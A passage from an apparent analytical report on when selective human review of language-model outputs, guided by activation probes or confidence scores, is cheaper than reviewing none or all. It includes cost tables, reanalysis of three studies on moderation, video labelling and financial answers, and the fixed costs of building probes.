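|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 81 | 1.2r |
| Next 100 | 54 | 1.9r |
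| Next 100 | 39 | 2.6r |
| Remaining 700 | 18 on average | 5.6r |

The next table gives the total cost of each policy in units of r, with the lowest cost in bold.

| Cost of one error | No review | Review 10% | Review 20% | Review 30% | Review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | **301** | 320 | 366 | 426 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 602 | 540 | **532** | 552 | 1,000 |
| 3r | 903 | 760 | 698 | **678** | 1,000 |
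| 5r | 1,505 | 1,200 | 1,030 | **930** | 1,000 |
| 10r | 3,010 | 2,300 | 1,860 | 1,560 | **1,000** |

Among these options, reviewing 20% is cheapest only when c is between 1.9r and 2.6r. A team that sets its review budget without comparing it with the cost of an error will probably review too few answers or too many.

At 10r, full review is the better choice, even though the probe ranks the answers just as well as before. Skipping an answer is now worthwhile only if it has less than a 10% chance of being wrong, and the 700 highest-scoring answers are wrong 18% of the time on average. The highest-scoring of these are probably wrong less often. If the top 100 contained only five errors, the team could skip those 100 answers until c reached 20r, so a filter might still save a little by identifying answers to skip. At 100r, it would have to find answers that are 99% certain to be right, and a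 probe with an AUROC of 0.79 is unlikely to find many.

If a team has time for only 200 reviews and can't hire anyone, it pays 200r whichever answers it picks. A random 200 would contain about 60 errors, so ranking by probe score prevents 75 more, whatever the value of c. A higher c makes the ranking more valuable, but it also strengthens the case for another reviewer, because the next 100 answers in the ranking contain 39 errors. The filter is therefore easiest to defend where people already review as much as they can, and harder to defend as a reason to cut back on full review.

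### A better model or weaker reviewers

Suppose a better model gets only 100 of the 1,000 answers wrong, and the probe's false-positive and false-negative rates stay the same. The probe flags 45 wrong answers and about 84 correct ones, and misses 55 errors. The filter costs less than no review when c is above 2.9r, and less than full review when c is below 15.8r. Its largest saving rises from 25% to 32%. Errors have to cost more than before to justify any review, but the filter is the cheapest policy over a wider range of error costs. This assumes that the remaining errors are as easy to detect as the old ones, which may not be true.

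Suppose there are again 301 errors, but reviewers recognise only four in five of those they see, close to the 77% that Beck and colleagues measured for figures from the wrong year or category. The filter then corrects 108 errors and leaves 193, while full review corrects 241 and leaves 60. The range in which the filter is cheapest moves from 1.5r–4.8r to 1.9r–6.0r. Both limits rise by a quarter because each review corrects fewer errors, and the review rule becomes p > r/(0.8c). Imperfect reviewers therefore weaken the case for both the filter and full review.

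### Savings that other studies report

Three studies report how much selective review saves. None of them uses an activation probe as the filter, but the decision about which model outputs people should review is the same. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies content moderation. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at TikTok. Hayes and colleagues (2026) give a financial example.

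| Study | Reported saving | Measured | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachar and colleagues | $127 to $38 on one test | Number of reviews and errors caught | Reviewers who catch every error; r/c of 0.64 |
| Chen and colleagues | 27–85% of human labour | Labour saved in deployment | Relative price of a human and a model label |
| Hayes and colleagues | $96,500 to $60,244 | Accuracy on benchmark questions | All prices; analysts who catch every error |

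#### Content moderation

Bachar and colleagues had language models judge whether texts and videos broke content rules. They trained a linear classifier to predict which verdicts were right, using token probabilities, stated confidence and whether the model had called a case inconclusive. Low-scoring verdicts went to human reviewers. They calculated the cost of a review as the time it took multiplied by the reviewer's hourly wage, and the cost of an error as the expected loss from customers who leave because of it. The paper doesn't state the wage, but it sets the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. At that ratio, a review is worthwhile only if the verdict has more than a 64% chance of being wrong.

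The main example is GPT-4o-mini on about 900 text verdicts, 150 of them wrong. Trusting every verdict cost $127, and the filter reduced this to $38. But the paper calculates cost as

c · (missed errors) + r · (reviews) − c · (caught errors)

The missed errors already exclude any error that a reviewer catches, so the last term counts that saving a second time. The published totals imply that reviewers read 148 verdicts and caught 100 to 105 errors. Counting each saving once gives a cost of roughly $123 to $127, about the same as without review. For GPT-4o-mini on videos, the same correction raises the reported cost from $22 to about $56–58, more than the $42 cost without review.

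The worked case gives a similar result. A ratio of 0.64 means c is about 1.6r, barely above the 1.5r at which reviewing 20% of the answers becomes worthwhile.

The classifier was still an improvement on a filter based on the gap between the two most likely tokens. That filter sent 331 text verdicts to review, more than twice as many, and caught only about 3 to 12 more errors. Bachar and colleagues also say that other cost ratios don't change their conclusions, but the figures they give for this can't come from their formula. As the price of a review goes up, the reported cost for GPT-4o-mini on texts falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178, but under the formula it can only rise.

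#### Video labelling

TikTok's system estimates the probability that a video breaks a particular rule. If the estimate is very high or very low, the system accepts the model's label, and otherwise people label the video. Chen and colleagues count labour as saved only if the overall quality of the labels is no worse than with human labelling alone, which avoids putting a price on errors.

| Type of violation | Human labour saved | Reported cost saving | Saving if the model runs on every video |
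|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive content | 27% | 25% | 20% |
| Clickbait | 52% | 48% | 45% |
| Inappropriate promotion | 85% | 79% | 78% |

The reported cost savings are based on a label from TikTok's own model costing 0.068 times as much as a human one, a figure the paper doesn't derive. The savings match a calculation that includes the model's cost only when the system accepts its label. But the model has to process every video before the system can tell whether the model is confident, so the last column includes its cost for all of them. The difference is small here because the model is inexpensive. With a commercial model at 0.34 to 0.51 of the human price, the reported saving of 13–18% on suggestive content would become a loss.

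The quality standard is easier to meet than it may sound, because human labels for suggestive content had an F1 score of only 0.730. The system could therefore accept many imperfect labels without lowering the overall quality. Comparing the system with human labelers is fair for a company that would otherwise rely on them. The comparison also shows a weakness in the worked case, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and counts every error that passes against the filter.

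Equal quality doesn't guarantee equal harm, however, because the errors may affect different people. Chen and colleagues' most advanced labeller wrongly marked 8.6% of acceptable videos as suggestive overall, but 13.2% in the language group where it did worst. TikTok also has staff check a random sample of the automatically accepted labels, at the same rate as for human labels.

#### Financial questions

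Hayes and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst's review costs $50, a junior analyst's costs $20 and an automatic answer costs $0.50. They applied these prices to 1,930 answers to benchmark questions on science, mathematics and general knowledge. Sending everything to senior analysts would cost $96,500. Using the score to assign each answer to a senior analyst, a junior analyst or no reviewer reduced this to $60,244. Of the 571 answers sent automatically, 27 were wrong.

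The filter saves $36,256, or about $1,343 for each error it misses. If errors cost less than that on average, and analysts catch every error in the answers they review, the filter costs less overall than full senior review. It costs less than no review if an error costs more than about $56. The filter is therefore the cheapest of the three options when an error costs between about 1.1 and 27 times as much as a $50 review, a much wider range than in Wang's case. More than half of the answers were wrong, so reviewers found something to correct in most of the answers they checked, and the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.952.

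That AUROC may be too high. On all the test questions held out from training, the score's AUROC was 0.863. Hayes and colleagues list only 905 held-out answers for the nine benchmarks in the financial example, so some of the example's 1,930 answers may have been training data. In a separate test on held-out questions, the answers the score rated safest were right 88–90% of the time, compared with 95% in the example. If 11% of the 571 automatic answers were wrong, 63 errors would be missed and the break-even cost would fall to about $580.

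The estimated labour saving is also smaller on the held-out test. People had to review 79% of the answers to bring overall accuracy to 95%. The paper compares this with 100% for review in random order, but about 48% of the answers were wrong before review, so reviewing and correcting a random 90% would also have reached the target. The filter therefore saved about 11 reviews per 100 answers, rather than the 21 implied by the paper's comparison.

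In a similar calculation for medical questions, the filter reduces the cost of checking 1,006 answers from $25,150 to $11,654 but misses 26 errors, a saving of $519 per missed error. Hayes and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not clinical evidence. If following the wrong advice harmed even a few of the 26 patients, the cost of that harm could easily exceed the saving, and full review would be better.

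### The fixed costs of a probe

None of these figures includes the cost of building the filter. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a one-time expense and compares methods only by what they cost to run. The probe does very well by that standard, but training is a one-time expense only as long as the model and the material stay the same.

Collecting labels is usually the largest part of the work of building a probe. Yang and colleagues trained probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly. To measure this, they sampled 100 answers to each question, which took up to 24 hours per dataset on one GPU. An error filter needs only one label per answer, so labeling would take much less computing time.

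If people, rather than a program, have to grade the training answers, the filter can take a long time to recover the cost of labelling. Each of Wang's probes was trained on about 4,900 answers. Suppose each label costs as much as a review, and c is 3.3r, the most favourable value for the filter. The filter then saves 250r per 1,000 answers compared with either full review or no review, so it has to process about 20,000 answers to pay for its labels. The probe saves only 80r more per 1,000 answers than P(True), which needs no training labels, so it has to process about 61,000 answers to pay for its labels relative to P(True). If the model changes before then, the team may never recover the cost.

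The labels cost less if they come from answers that customers are about to receive, because the reviewer also fixes the errors. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen answers prevents about 30 errors. At c = 3.3r, this saves about as much as the reviews cost, so the labels are effectively free. At c = 2r, it saves only 60r, so the 100 labels have a net cost of 40r. Audits also recover part of their cost. Checking 100 unflagged answers finds about 21 errors, which saves 69r at c = 3.3r. The remaining cost of about 31r reduces the saving on 1,000 answers from 250r to about 219r.

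TikTok's first automatic labellers, which were full models trained on video and not probes, each needed between 1 and 5 million human labels up front. The company labels about 200,000 videos a day, so 5 million labels are 25 days of work for its whole labelling operation. If a labeller saved 27% of the work on every video, it would take about three months to save as much work as those labels required. Chen and colleagues note that the labelling rules often change monthly, and the later versions of their system read the written rules instead of learning them from new labels.

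The storage needed depends on which activations the team saves. In Qwen3-8B, the activation vector for one token at one layer has 4,096 entries and takes up about 8 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. Saving one averaged vector per answer, as Wang's probe requires, takes about 50 megabytes for all 6,105 answers. A team that wants to compare layers could save an average for each of the 37 points between layers, which takes about 1.9 gigabytes. Saving every token at every layer would let it test any probe design later, but this takes about 740 gigabytes at 400 tokens per answer. The team could save space by keeping only the text and running the model over it again, provided it still has the old version of the model.

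Whether a probe is worth using also depends on how well the model can judge itself. Yang and colleagues compared probes with stated confidence and a version of P(True) on seven datasets, with every method working from the question alone. They used the Brier score to compare each method's predictions with the model's actual success rate. The probe scored best on all seven datasets for Olmo-3-7B and on five for Qwen3-8B. For gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence adjusted with labelled examples beat the probe on six datasets and tied on the other, without any access to activations.
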